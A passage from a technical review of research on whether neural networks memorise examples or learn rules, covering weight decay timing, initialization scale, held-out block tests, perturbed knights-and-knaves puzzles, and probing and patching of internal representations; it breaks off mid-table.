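The difference between early and middle decay is far too large to be chance variation between a few runs. The near tie between 93% and 91% is less certain, because when Ali repeated the comparison with the same settings, decay in the second quarter of training scored 94% and constant decay 77%.

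The late runs don't fit well with Ali's conclusion that a short critical window decides whether a network memorises or learns the rule. According to the paper's introduction, networks given weight decay only in the last quarter of training perform at chance, but their measured average was 74%. These networks had already trained for 15,000 steps without decay and had presumably memorised their examples, yet weight decay still gave most of its benefit. This fits better with the efficiency argument, in which weight decay can replace a memorising solution with the rule long after the network has fitted its training set.

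The start of the window is very sharp. When 5,000 steps of decay began at step 0, accuracy was 15%. When they began at step 100, it averaged 61%, with large differences between runs, and when they began at step 400, it was 93%. Ali's explanation is that neither solution has developed in the first few hundred steps, so decay can't favour one over the other. But decay that begins at step 0 also covers steps 400 to 5,000, when it should be able to favour one, so its lack of effect at first can't explain why the whole period failed.

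A more likely explanation is that strong decay from the first step does harm, perhaps because it shrinks the weights before the network has learned anything. Weaker decay from the first step worked well, and in Ali's other experiments a constant coefficient of 0.003 or more left most networks at chance. Running the strong decay from step 0 to step 5,400 would help settle this, since that range includes every step the successful run covered.

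The published coefficients are also hard to reconcile with such large effects. Ali's update rule multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, 0.003, so 5,000 steps with a coefficient of 0.004 would shrink an unused weight by only about 6%. The code may have left out the learning rate, which would make the decay hundreds of times stronger. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check how much the weights actually shrink.

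### How small the starting weights should be

Ali sets the standard deviation to γ/√d, so a larger γ means larger starting weights, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' γ. The table converts three of the scales Ali tried, for a layer with 64 inputs. Each row covers 12 random starts, with 5,000 steps of well-timed decay.

| Ali's γ | Standard deviation | Equivalent γ for Zhang and colleagues | Runs above 50% on unseen pairs | Mean accuracy |
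|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.67 | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 | 85% |
| 1.1 | 0.138 | 0.48 | 12 of 12 | 97% |

The smallest starting weights gave the least reliable results. Some of the 12 networks that began with them exceeded 99%, but four ended between 18% and 27%. All 12 had the same data and settings, so these differences came only from the random start.

This contradicts the advice that smaller starting weights are always better, but it doesn't disprove the three phases. The phase 3 example of γ = 0.8 would be about 0.29 on Ali's scale, well below the range in the table. Small weights could also help more on additions because a network can exploit the order of numbers, while Ali's reshuffled symbols have no order. Ali's networks also trained on far fewer examples and for less than a quarter as many steps.

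Ali offers a theory of why small weights might be unreliable, based on a simplified network whose output is

f(k, i, j) = M_ij e_k + (u_jᵀ W₂ u_i) W₁ e_k.

Here e_k is the vector for the starting symbol, and u_i and u_j are those for the two operations. M_ij is a separate table for each pair of operations and represents memorising, while W₁ and W₂ are shared by all pairs and represent the rule. Learning M_ij takes the same time whatever the starting scale. The shared part depends on a product of two small matrices, so its learning speed is proportional to the square of Ali's γ, and halving the starting weights quarters that speed.

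If this applied to real transformers, small starting weights would favour memorising unless weight decay counteracted this, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. The two accounts differ because Ali lets the network memorise in a single layer, while Zhang and colleagues assume any solution has to grow from small weights.

But the shared part of the formula can't represent the rule, because the expression in brackets is a single number. For a given starting symbol, changing the pair of operations only stretches, shrinks or reverses the same vector, W₁e_k, while different pairs generally need entirely different answers. The calculation shows that a product of two small matrices learns slowly, but not that a model is slow to learn to compose operations, so Ali's measurements are better evidence than the theory.

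Starting weights can also be too small. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the exponent form, like Zhang and colleagues. Its language models improved as γ rose from 0.5 to 1 and got worse beyond 1. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, and at the start of training all these additions together are about d^(1−γ) times as large as the original vector. The two are about the same size at γ = 1, but at higher γ the layers add so little that the network starts out passing its input through almost unchanged.

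At first, the benefit of γ = 1 nearly vanished in larger models. It lowered the prediction error by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced this to two features of the architecture. The normalisation step, which rescales vectors between layers, included a constant that was larger than the tiny values being rescaled. Attention also concentrated too heavily on the first token. After they corrected both, the benefit persisted in the larger models.

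In the corrected 1.5-billion-parameter model, γ = 1 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.7% to 7.6%. Hang and colleagues see such gains as evidence that small weights favour reasoning over memorising. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, rose almost as much, from 8.8% to 13.0%. Small starting weights seem to have made this model better in general, and the results don't show that it memorised less.

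*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) recommends keeping the exponent γ constant as models grow, instead of the standard deviation of the starting weights. Language models trained this way improved faster with both model size and data size.

### Where the effect changes or disappears

Ali's timing effect held under some changes to the training set-up. With stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm, weight decay in the second quarter of training gave 99% accuracy on unseen pairs, against 32% for early decay and 52% for constant decay. In four-layer networks, decay in the middle of training gave about 50%, with the nine runs ranging from below 20% to above 65%, and constant decay gave 15%. A weight decay coefficient that works for one depth or training algorithm can therefore fail for another, even with the same 720 examples.

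On modular addition, networks generalised more slowly when weight decay was limited to part of training. Ali trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 67. With constant decay, they reached 95% accuracy on new equations after about 700 steps. When decay acted only between 10% and 60% of the way through training, they took about 3,500 steps. Both groups ended near 100%. In the slower group, decay started later, and it was also half as much in total because Ali didn't increase the coefficient this time to make up for the shorter period.

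Ali trained a two-layer network with vectors of just 32 numbers on the version of SCAN in which "jump" appears only by itself in training. The network did not produce any complete action sequence correctly in the test, whether weight decay was absent, early, in the middle or constant. It got 49% of individual tokens right without decay and between 55% and 57% with it.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' success on SCAN, because they used a larger network and an easier command. "Turn left" is easier than "jump" because combined commands such as "walk left" already require the network to output a left turn alongside other actions, whereas the action for "jump" is unfamiliar in combinations. Ali reasonably concludes that unless a network is able to learn the rule, the timing of weight decay can't affect whether it memorises or applies the rule.

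The best weight decay strength can also depend on the kind of reasoning. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 helped networks learn to reason by analogy sooner, while a coefficient of 1.0 prevented them from learning it, though they still learned to compose facts. Tuning weight decay on composition alone could therefore lead an experimenter to choose a value that prevents networks from learning analogy.

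### What this means for claims about data

The number of examples a network needs to learn the rule depends on its starting weights, weight decay and learning rate, so a claim about that number is incomplete without them. With 900,000 sequences, Zhang and colleagues' networks ended in any of the three phases. With 720 examples, Ali's networks scored from 10% to nearly 100% on unseen pairs.

More data can still help within a fixed configuration, as it did on PrOntoQA with large starting weights. Such a result can establish at most where the change happens for that configuration.

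Even with a fixed weight decay coefficient, the total amount of decay can grow with the training set. If every network trains for 210 epochs with the same batch size and learning rate schedule, a network with ten times as many examples takes ten times as many steps, and weight decay acts at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00025 and a coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by about 21% in 9,200 steps but by about 90% in 92,000. The larger training set would therefore come with much stronger pressure against memorising, and part of the apparent effect of data could be due to weight decay.

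Training every network for the same number of steps removes this difference, though each example then appears less often in the larger sets. An experimenter could also keep the number of epochs fixed and lower the weight decay coefficient as the training set grows, so that the total shrinkage stays the same. If the networks still changed from memorising to applying the rule at the same training set size in both setups, accumulated weight decay would be an unlikely explanation.

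## Which tests on inputs and answers show whether a model applies rules?

The usual test of generalisation is to shuffle all the questions, train on most of them and test on the rest. A network that has only stored its training answers fails this test, but a network can pass it without applying the rule by estimating each answer from similar questions. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 99 by training on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible questions, and 47 + 48 is not among them. The training set may contain 46 + 48 = 94 and 48 + 48 = 96, and the average of those answers is 95, which is correct. Four such pairs of neighbouring questions surround 47 + 48, and the training set has about a 93% chance of containing at least one complete pair.

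Estimating like this works on questions the network has never seen, so it isn't strictly memorisation. It isn't rule-based either, because it needs training examples close to the question. To tell estimating from applying rules, researchers have to remove those nearby examples from the training data.

### Removing a block of questions

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed every addition in which both numbers were from 40 to 60 from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the remaining 95% of the questions and tested it on the 441 missing ones. Each number from 40 to 60 still appeared in training with 79 numbers outside that range, so none was new to the network.

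GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the missing square but failed in the middle. When trained on a random 70% of the questions, it had scored 100% on the rest. Leaving out only the square gave it more training examples than that, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures. The same pattern appeared in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. When Hu and colleagues shrank the side of the square from 20 to 10, GPT-2 answered everything in it correctly. Larger squares lowered its accuracy, as expected if it relied on similar training cases.

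Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each step of the addition. The holes then appeared in particular kinds of question instead. For 47 + 48, GPT-2 has to work out 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 4 + 4 + 1. It failed on questions like this but could answer 42 + 43, which needs no carry. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 could only repeat steps it had seen.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about direct answers. All sums of two numbers in the forties fell inside the held-out square, and the units column never receives a carry, so no training example contained the step 4 + 4 + 1. The network could have worked it out by adding 1 to 4 + 4. But Hu and colleagues accept that even a rule-based solution stores some basic facts, such as the sums of single digits. Their test removed one of these facts from the training set, whereas a fair test leaves every component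 of the rule in it.

### Do more data and larger models fill the hole?

Hu and colleagues tested whether more data would help by extending the numbers from below 100 to below 200 and then below 500, which made the dataset up to 25 times as large. The holes remained, and they conclude that more data helps little. However, they also enlarged the missing square in proportion, from a side of 20 to a side of 100. This moved its centre from about 10 to about 50 steps away from the nearest training question, so the test became harder as the data grew. Keeping the square at its original size would show the effect of the extra data much more clearly.

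The hole also depends on how the network is trained. With small starting weights or strong weight decay, Zhang and colleagues' networks generally answered correctly in a similar gap on an addition task. Hu and colleagues' claim that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases is therefore too broad.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 for 20,000 epochs, with settings that normally lead to grokking, including strong weight decay. The same set-up reaches 100% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the addition table. When the training data left out a square covering about 8% of the table, accuracy in the square improved late in training but stayed far below training accuracy, despite the strong weight decay. A critical data size measured on random splits may therefore not apply when the same number of examples leaves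 a gap in the table.

Results for larger models were mixed. Llama-2-7B, trained from random weights on base-9 addition, scored 30% in the missing square and 92% on a random split. Its errors show how it used nearby answers. For example, it correctly answered 400 + 388 = 788 but gave 500 for 400 + 400. The correct answer is 800, one more than 788, because 400 comes right after 388 in base 9.

GPT-3.5-turbo did far better when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition with a much larger block missing, about 90,000 questions or 18.5% of the total. It scored 97.5% in the block, against almost 100% on a random split. This result fits better with a rule applied imperfectly than with reliance on cases. The middle of the block was about 150 steps from the nearest training question, so a model that depended on close neighbours should have failed on most of the block. Hu and colleagues, however,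 count the remaining errors as a hole and as evidence of reliance on cases.

A pretrained model can also pass because of what it learned before the experiment. Hu and colleagues found no clear hole when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition. They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, and the hole reappeared. The model had apparently learned something useful about digits in pretraining, which may or may not have been a rule for adding.

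Researchers can try the same idea on a trained model by removing examples from its prompt. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo base-9 sums, which it could rarely do unaided, together with ten worked examples. Five were random and five were very similar to the question. Hiding the similar examples hurt performance more than hiding the random ones on all 14 questions they tested. But they had chosen those 14 because the examples helped so much, so the result may not hold for other questions.

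To remedy the holes, they wrote the rule for addition into the prompt as a short digit-by-digit program and trained models to recite each line as they carried it out. After training on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B answered about 90% of nine-digit sums correctly, compared with less than 40% when it had learned from worked steps alone. GPT-3.5-turbo needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited the rules, but removing the recitation greatly reduced accuracy. These models needed few examples because they didn't have to discover the rule, so the 100 examples can't be compared with the amounts of data in the other experiments.

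### When similar questions have the opposite answer

Some similarity-based methods can still guess a little way into a missing block. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, prevented this by using a rule that takes three cells, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if the number of ones is odd. Suppose training omits the pattern 111, which gives 1. The three most similar patterns, 011, 101 and 110, all give 0, so copying the nearest answer fails. Of all seven remaining patterns, four give 0 and three give 1, so a majority vote also fails. Gray proved that a wide range of similarity-based methods must fail on this rule.

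The networks were two-layer transformers that predicted how a row of 101 cells would change over four steps, with the rule applied to every cell at each step. Gray ignored their predictions wherever the missing pattern occurred, so they were not trained directly on its result. But a wrong prediction there caused errors in nearby cells one step later, and those errors counted in training.

After 50 epochs, the networks found the missing result in 8 of 80 runs. On the patterns that had failed at first, they found it in 47 of 60 runs with 220 epochs. So a transformer can learn part of a rule that it would get wrong by relying on similar examples, though not reliably.

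Gray also tested a rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. All ten networks succeeded when training could trace later errors back through all four steps, but none did when they predicted only one step ahead. A separate calculation showed that two steps of data are enough to work out the hidden results but one is not, which explains the failures. Failing on a held-out case is therefore evidence against a rule-based solution only if the training data are enough to determine the answer.

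In a second experiment, similar to the two-operation task, Gray trained networks on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of seven whole-number operations and tested them on the remaining pair. In the four cases Gray examined most closely, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% when the networks wrote out the intermediate result, and from 6% to 33% when they did not. Similarity-based methods scored at most about 18%.

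*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) left whole rules out of training on visual pattern puzzles. Models did well on familiar patterns but badly on new combinations of rules. They still predicted a high share of the individual tokens correctly, which made them look more capable than they were. Counting only fully correct answers is therefore safer on multi-step tasks.

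### Changing a puzzle the model has solved

Researchers can also change questions that a trained model already answers correctly. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

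Changing one word makes Oliver say that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, so the correct answer becomes that both are knights. The new puzzle takes the same kind of reasoning, but a model that has stored the old answer will still label Jacob a knave.

Xie and colleagues combine accuracy before the change with consistency after it:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 900 of its 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 540 of them after a change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 0.6, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, which means it solves 36% of the training puzzles only in their original form.

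A model that reasons but makes careless mistakes can also score above zero without memorising. If it gets any puzzle right 70% of the time, it also solves 70% of the changed puzzles, which gives a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The highest score such a model can get is 0.25, when it is right half the time. A high score on training puzzles is therefore much better evidence of memorising if the score on new puzzles is clearly lower, since careless mistakes would affect both.

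Xie and colleagues measured both. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to eight, and on a smaller set for two. On the eight-person training puzzles, scores reached about 0.5, which is too high for careless mistakes alone to explain. Scores were generally lower on new puzzles. They were also lower when only the wording changed, such as the names or the order of the statements, so the models had not simply stored the text.

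The effect was much larger when the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models got almost everything wrong, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. The usual meaning of "knight" probably caused this, rather than memory of particular puzzles. Similarly, Yin and Wang's networks did poorly on chains of letters when the test left out intermediate letters, probably because neighbouring letters had always appeared together in training. A model that has learned the steps can still fail after a change because the new format is unfamiliar.

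In a more precise version of the test, the researcher predicts which parts of the answer should change and which should stay the same. In Gray's two-operation task, the network had to identify both operations from the numbers it received. Gray replaced only the numbers that determine one operation. The network identified the new operation correctly in 77–100% of cases, depending on the operation. When Gray changed the numbers for the first operation, the network still identified the second correctly in 94–100% of cases. If the network had stored one answer for each pair of operations, there would be little reason to expect half of that answer to stay the same.

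Small changes to the questions can also reveal differences between models that score about the same on a standard test. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compares the same model after three and ten epochs of training on mathematics. The three-epoch version scored 75.6% on a standard test, and the ten-epoch version scored 76.4%. With a harmless opening sentence added to each question, their averages were 74.1% and 72.4%, and on six less familiar test sets they were 60.2% and 58.1%. The gaps are small and come from a single pair of models, but the three-epoch version did better in both of these comparisons.

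### Memorising and reasoning in one model

As Xie and colleagues trained their models for longer, the memorisation score on the training puzzles and accuracy on new puzzles both rose, while the share of solved puzzles that the models got wrong after a change fell. The score could still rise because it is that share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles, which was rising quickly. The figures below are made up to illustrate this.

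| Stage of training | Training accuracy | Solved puzzles that fail after a change | Memorisation score | Solved before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 70% | 0.28 | 12% |
| Late | 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 47.5% |

In the table, the number of puzzles the model solves only in their original form rises, and so does the number it solves in both forms. Memorising and reasoning can therefore increase together in the same model while the number of unsolved puzzles falls, so a rising score doesn't mean that memorising is replacing reasoning.

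The models did learn something general, since training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. A simple classifier could also partly predict which puzzles a model had memorised from the text of the puzzles and their solutions. Given one puzzle that the model still solved after the change and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 63–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

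Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on either 1,000 or 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it only the answers. The model trained on 10,000 solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with one in 256 for random guessing, and about 90% of those with four or five people. Stored answers can't account for this, because there are around 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles. The model trained on 10,000 did much better than the one trained on 1,000 at every puzzle size, but both trained for five epochs, so it also had ten times as many training steps. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the memorisation score falls as the training set grows.

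In a control experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved. They suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that remained correct. However, they chose at random how many roles to reverse, from one to all. If every number was equally likely, fewer than half of the roles were correct on average. Llama3-8B may also have improved partly by learning how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but did when at most half were. The control is therefore weak evidence that models can learn to reason without correct answers.

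The training method also affects how much a model memorises rather than applying rules. *Logic-RL*, by a different group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used the same score to compare two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. When the model learned from its own correct solutions, its memorisation score rose quickly, but its accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose much more, while the memorisation score hardly changed or fell. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training set, from 1% to 67%.

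The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the models' solutions also differed in length. The first model learned from the shortest correct solutions it had produced, while the second model's solutions grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Writing out more of the reasoning could explain much of the second model's advantage. Reinforcement learning also doesn't prevent memorising in general. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way memorised false statements they had made up, most of all on the hardest questions. A penalty for moving too far from the original model barely reduced this.

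### Matching answers to familiar fragments

An earlier test checked whether models did better on steps that had appeared in training, without changing the training set or the questions. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) broke each problem into a graph of small calculations. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28, the carried 6 and the sum 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to 343. They then counted how often each step, together with all the steps leading up to it, had occurred in the training data.

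Dziri and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications and, separately, on a problem of choosing numbers from a list. Parts of the computation graph had appeared in training much more often for new questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers mostly match fragments of a problem to fragments from their training data instead of working through the problem systematically.

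On multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps, so those answers can't have come entirely from the steps.

The link between familiar fragments and correct answers is only a correlation, so it is harder to interpret. Fragments that occur often may also be easier, and a model that applies rules could make fewer mistakes on steps that were more common in training. Hu and colleagues' method is stronger here because it removes the supposed source of the answer and checks whether the model still gives that answer. The fragment count is also of little use for long calculations, because almost none of their larger fragments occur in training.

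Dziri and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steeply as problems got longer, and proved that this should happen under simple assumptions about errors. Their proof applies equally to a model that follows the right rule imperfectly. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time and mistakes are never corrected, the model solves a 50-step problem only about 60% of the time. Falling accuracy on longer problems therefore doesn't show on its own that a model is matching fragments.

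The models in that study are long out of date. In the *Logic-RL* tests, GPT-4o averaged 37% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, while o3-mini-high, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 94%. Counting fragments is still useful when researchers have the full training data but lack the resources to retrain the model.

### A procedure for a new task

No single test can tell all the solutions apart, but a researcher who trains small networks from scratch can combine several tests with little extra effort.

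1. Train on at least six training set sizes, each about twice the last, with ten or more random starts per size. Keep the starting weights, the weight decay and the number of training steps the same, and record both the steps and the epochs that each network needs to fit its examples.
2. Before training, set aside the same questions for every size: a random sample, a block of neighbouring questions and some combinations of operations. Every single number and operation should still occur in the smallest training set, and the training data should contain enough information to work out the held-out answers.
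3. Take the training questions that each network solves and change one element so that the right answer changes. On the two-operation task, "23, a, b" with the answer 29 could become "23, a, c" with the answer 26. The changed question must not be in the training set, or a lookup table would pass. Do the same with questions the network solves in the random sample, and compare the two memorisation scores.
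4. At each size, train the same networks on shuffled answers as a control.

For each test, the share of random starts that pass is more useful than the average accuracy. Wrong answers are worth keeping too, as the experiment with a false result for "c then d" showed.

If networks improve on everything else as the training set grows but still fail on the held-out combinations, they have probably moved from storing answers to pair-level memorisation. If they instead start to answer new combinations correctly at about the training-set size where they begin to fit the real answers faster than the shuffled ones, the training curve and their answers would both suggest a change from memorising to applying the rule.

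## What inside the network shows which strategy it uses?

A network that chains facts without writing out the steps has to compute each intermediate result within its layers. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", it has to identify Jennifer's instructor, Robert, before it can find his teacher, Anna. A network that has stored the answer doesn't need to identify Robert. Researchers can therefore look inside a network for bridge entities such as Robert, which is useful when two networks give the same answers but may reach them differently.

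A rule-based solution doesn't always produce the intermediate result. On "23, a, b", a network could add 5 to get 28 and then add 1. It could also combine the two operations into +6 first and then add 6 to 23. Both methods work on pairs of operations that never occurred in training, but only the first produces 28. Skipping the intermediate result is much harder on k-hop questions, because the facts are arbitrary and "teacher of the instructor" can't be reduced to one simple operation.

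### Reading the bridge entity from a layer

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can recover a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. Yao and colleagues probed the 12-layer network that had learned four-hop questions from 2 million examples. They froze its weights, recorded its vectors at every layer and position, and trained linear classifiers to identify the bridge entities. A linear classifier scores each candidate by multiplying the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and adding the results. They used 80% of the four-hop test questions to train the classifiers and the rest to evaluate them, where guessing would be right 1% of the time.

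At the last token of the prompt, a space just before the answer, the classifiers could identify all three bridge entities and the final answer. They did badly at the other positions after the person's name. Positions before the name can't contain this information, because the transformer computes each position only from that position and earlier ones.

A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about Robert, but not that the network uses it. The training set also included profiles, which state that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, so a network could encode Robert whenever it reads about Jennifer's instructor and still take its answer from a stored list. The classifier could also derive Robert itself from the name and the relation. This is less likely with a linear classifier, because if the vector holds the name and the relation separately, the classifier can only add a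 score for each, which is generally not enough to reproduce a table of random facts. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the network may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Swapping in a vector from another question

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in a particular vector. The researcher runs the network on two questions, copies the vector at one layer and position from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The effect is the drop in the probability of the right answer to the first question. For example, if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the effect is 0.85.

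Yao and colleagues chose the second question to differ from the first in only one person along the chain. To test the first bridge entity, they used two questions that go through different people at the first step but the same people afterwards. If the network has reached only the first bridge entity by a given layer, the swap replaces it with the wrong person, and the remaining relations will usually lead to a wrong answer. If the network has already reached the second bridge entity, the swap should have little effect, because that person is the same in both questions.

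On average over 3,000 questions, swapping the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in the first layer and little effect in higher ones. Swapping the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and swapping later ones mattered in deeper layers. Looking up one person after another would produce this order. Swaps at earlier positions in the prompt had no effect, which supports the probing result that the chaining happens at the last token.

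The probability can also fall because the swap damaged the vector, since the copied vector carries everything the other question left in it. But general damage would not follow the order of the hops, so it can't explain the whole pattern. A stricter test would check whether the network outputs the name of the person reached by following the remaining relations from the new first bridge entity, as it should if it chains facts. Measuring only the probability of the original answer doesn't show this.

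Both experiments used a network that already answered almost every question correctly. The network that trained on half as many questions and reached 6.3% accuracy would be a useful comparison. It may have found no bridge entities, or only the first. Yao and colleagues did observe partly built chains. When they trained a network on short chains before long ones, it developed the mechanisms for the first hops in the early stages and built the later hops on them.

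### Matching tokens in a prompt

When the prompt states the facts, researchers can trace the look-ups through individual weight matrices. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, did this for prompts made of number pairs. With the pairs 59 to 67 and 67 to 74, a three-layer network takes two steps from 59 as follows:

1. In the first layer, the second number of each pair takes in a copy of the first. The position of 67 in the first pair now also holds 59, and the position of 74 also holds 67.
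2. In the second layer, the last position of the prompt, which holds the starting number 59, finds the position with the copy of 59 and fetches 67 from it.
3. In the third layer, the last position finds the copy of 67 and fetches 74, the answer.

Tian and colleagues call the first operation "adjacent position matching" and the other two "same token matching". Each further step repeats the same operation in another layer.

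In the third layer, the network has to find the position that holds a copy of 67, not the position in the first pair where 67 is the token itself. The two differ because each layer multiplies what it copies by its own matrix before adding it to the vector. Wang and colleagues call these separate storage places "buffers". If the matrices are random and the vectors are wide, the buffers' contents hardly interfere with each other. Comparing two vectors of width d that each hold n items produces noise of order n/√d. For two items and a width of 400, the noise is about 0.1, compared with about 1 for a true match.

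Wang and colleagues split the pairs by the difference between their numbers, so that every pair in the test was new. Training could include 23 to 27, for example, but not 23 to 25. The network scored 100%, although storing pairs from training would not have helped. They then made the test harder by using intermediate numbers from outside the training range of 20 to 100, such as 110, whose vectors were still random because they had never occurred in training. The network answered over 82% of these harder questions correctly. It had learned nothing about the unfamiliar numbers, so it must usually have matched them to their copies through a general comparison.

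To measure this ability, Wang and colleagues defined

matching score = average over all tokens i of softmax(XKXᵀ)ᵢᵢ.

X contains the vectors of n tokens, one per row. K is the product of the weight matrices that act on a token when one layer stores it and another compares it with the stored copies. The score is the average share of attention that a token would give to its own copy. It is 1 if every token attends only to its own copy, and 1/n if attention is spread evenly. If K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves directions unchanged, even an untrained random vector will match itself better than it matches others.

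During training, the score rose together with accuracy on new pairs and untrained numbers. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, low scores also coincided with failure on unseen pairs. That version labels its starting-weight settings in reverse. By its own formula, an exponent of 1 gives the smallest starting weights, and networks with that exponent generalised best. Readers comparing the settings may want to check the labels against later versions, such as *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

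Two other results go beyond correlation. Wang and colleagues set the weights of an eight-layer network by hand to implement this mechanism, and the network could follow seven-step chains without any training. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient, though not that trained networks always use it. They also modified GPT-2 with random matrices to encourage this kind of matching, which cut the training time needed to generalise on PrOntoQA by 75%. Better matching therefore seems to help on the task that produced the slow-then-fast curve, but the result doesn't show whether unmodified networks start to match tokens at the training set size where the curve turns.

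A low matching score doesn't prove that a network memorises. In a four-layer network that took four steps, Wang and colleagues found that most of the later matching used the positions of tokens in the prompt rather than the tokens themselves, which a score based on the tokens would miss. They also studied networks with a single attention head. In a network with several, the heads could share the matching in ways that the score for any one head doesn't capture.

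### Hiding the second operation

On the two-operation task, the first operation gives 28 for four different inputs: 23 with a, 27 with b, 30 with c and 36 with d. A network that carries out the operations in turn should treat these inputs alike between the first operation and the second, but one that has learned each pair of operations as a unit need not.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two-layer networks. They masked the second operation by cutting the attention links that carry its information to the output, then measured the cosine similarity between the output vectors of different inputs, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In networks that had learned the single operations, inputs with the same intermediate value gave similar vectors. The similarity was generally low in networks with pair-level memorisation, even in those that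 ignored the order of the operations.

They also masked the starting number, so that the output depended on the pair of operations and the irrelevant numbers. In networks that had stored answers, the outputs for different pairs overlapped with no clear structure. In networks that had memorised pairs of operations, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each ordered pair or, with smaller starting weights, a shared cluster for "c then d" and "d then c". Networks that have learned the single operations also put both orders in one cluster, so this test can't distinguish them from networks that have memorised unordered pairs, but masking the second operation can.

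Like a probe, masking shows that the network represents the intermediate value but not that the second step uses it. Masking also gives the network an input with only one operation, which never occurred in training. Patching could test whether the second step uses the intermediate value. If it does, researchers can predict exactly how a patch will affect the answer. Suppose the network is working on "23, a, b", and the researcher replaces its intermediate vector with the one from "24, a". The answer should change from 29 to 30. With the vector from "27, b", where the intermediate value is also 28, the answer should stay at 29.

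### Measures read from the weights

Some measures use only the network's weights, without test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for condensation, in which the input weights of many neurons come to point in a few shared directions, so that the network behaves like a smaller one. They measured the cosine similarity between neurons in the first layer's query matrix, which produces the queries for attention. Networks that stored answers showed no significant clustering, those with pair-level memorisation showed a little, and those that had learned the single operations showed a lot.

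The token vectors also became more orderly in networks that had learned the single operations. When plotted in two dimensions, the number vectors formed a regular arrangement, with steps of 3 in one direction and 4 in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the operations, whose effects differ by sums of 3s and 4s. For example, the four inputs that lead to 28 start with 23, 27, 30 and 36, which are 4, 3 and 6 apart. The arrangement therefore places numbers according to which of them can lead to the same intermediate value. This is more specific evidence for the rule than clustering, which shows only that the weights are simple.

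To summarise how simple a weight matrix is, Zhang and colleagues used its stable rank. Any matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values σ. The stable rank is

stable rank = (sum of all σ²) / (largest σ)².

Ali used a related measure, the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of all σ)² / (sum of all σ²).

Both equal 1 if the matrix has a single non-zero singular value, and equal its width if all its singular values are the same. Between these extremes they can differ greatly, as these made-up matrices of width 64 show.

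| Singular values | Stable rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 |
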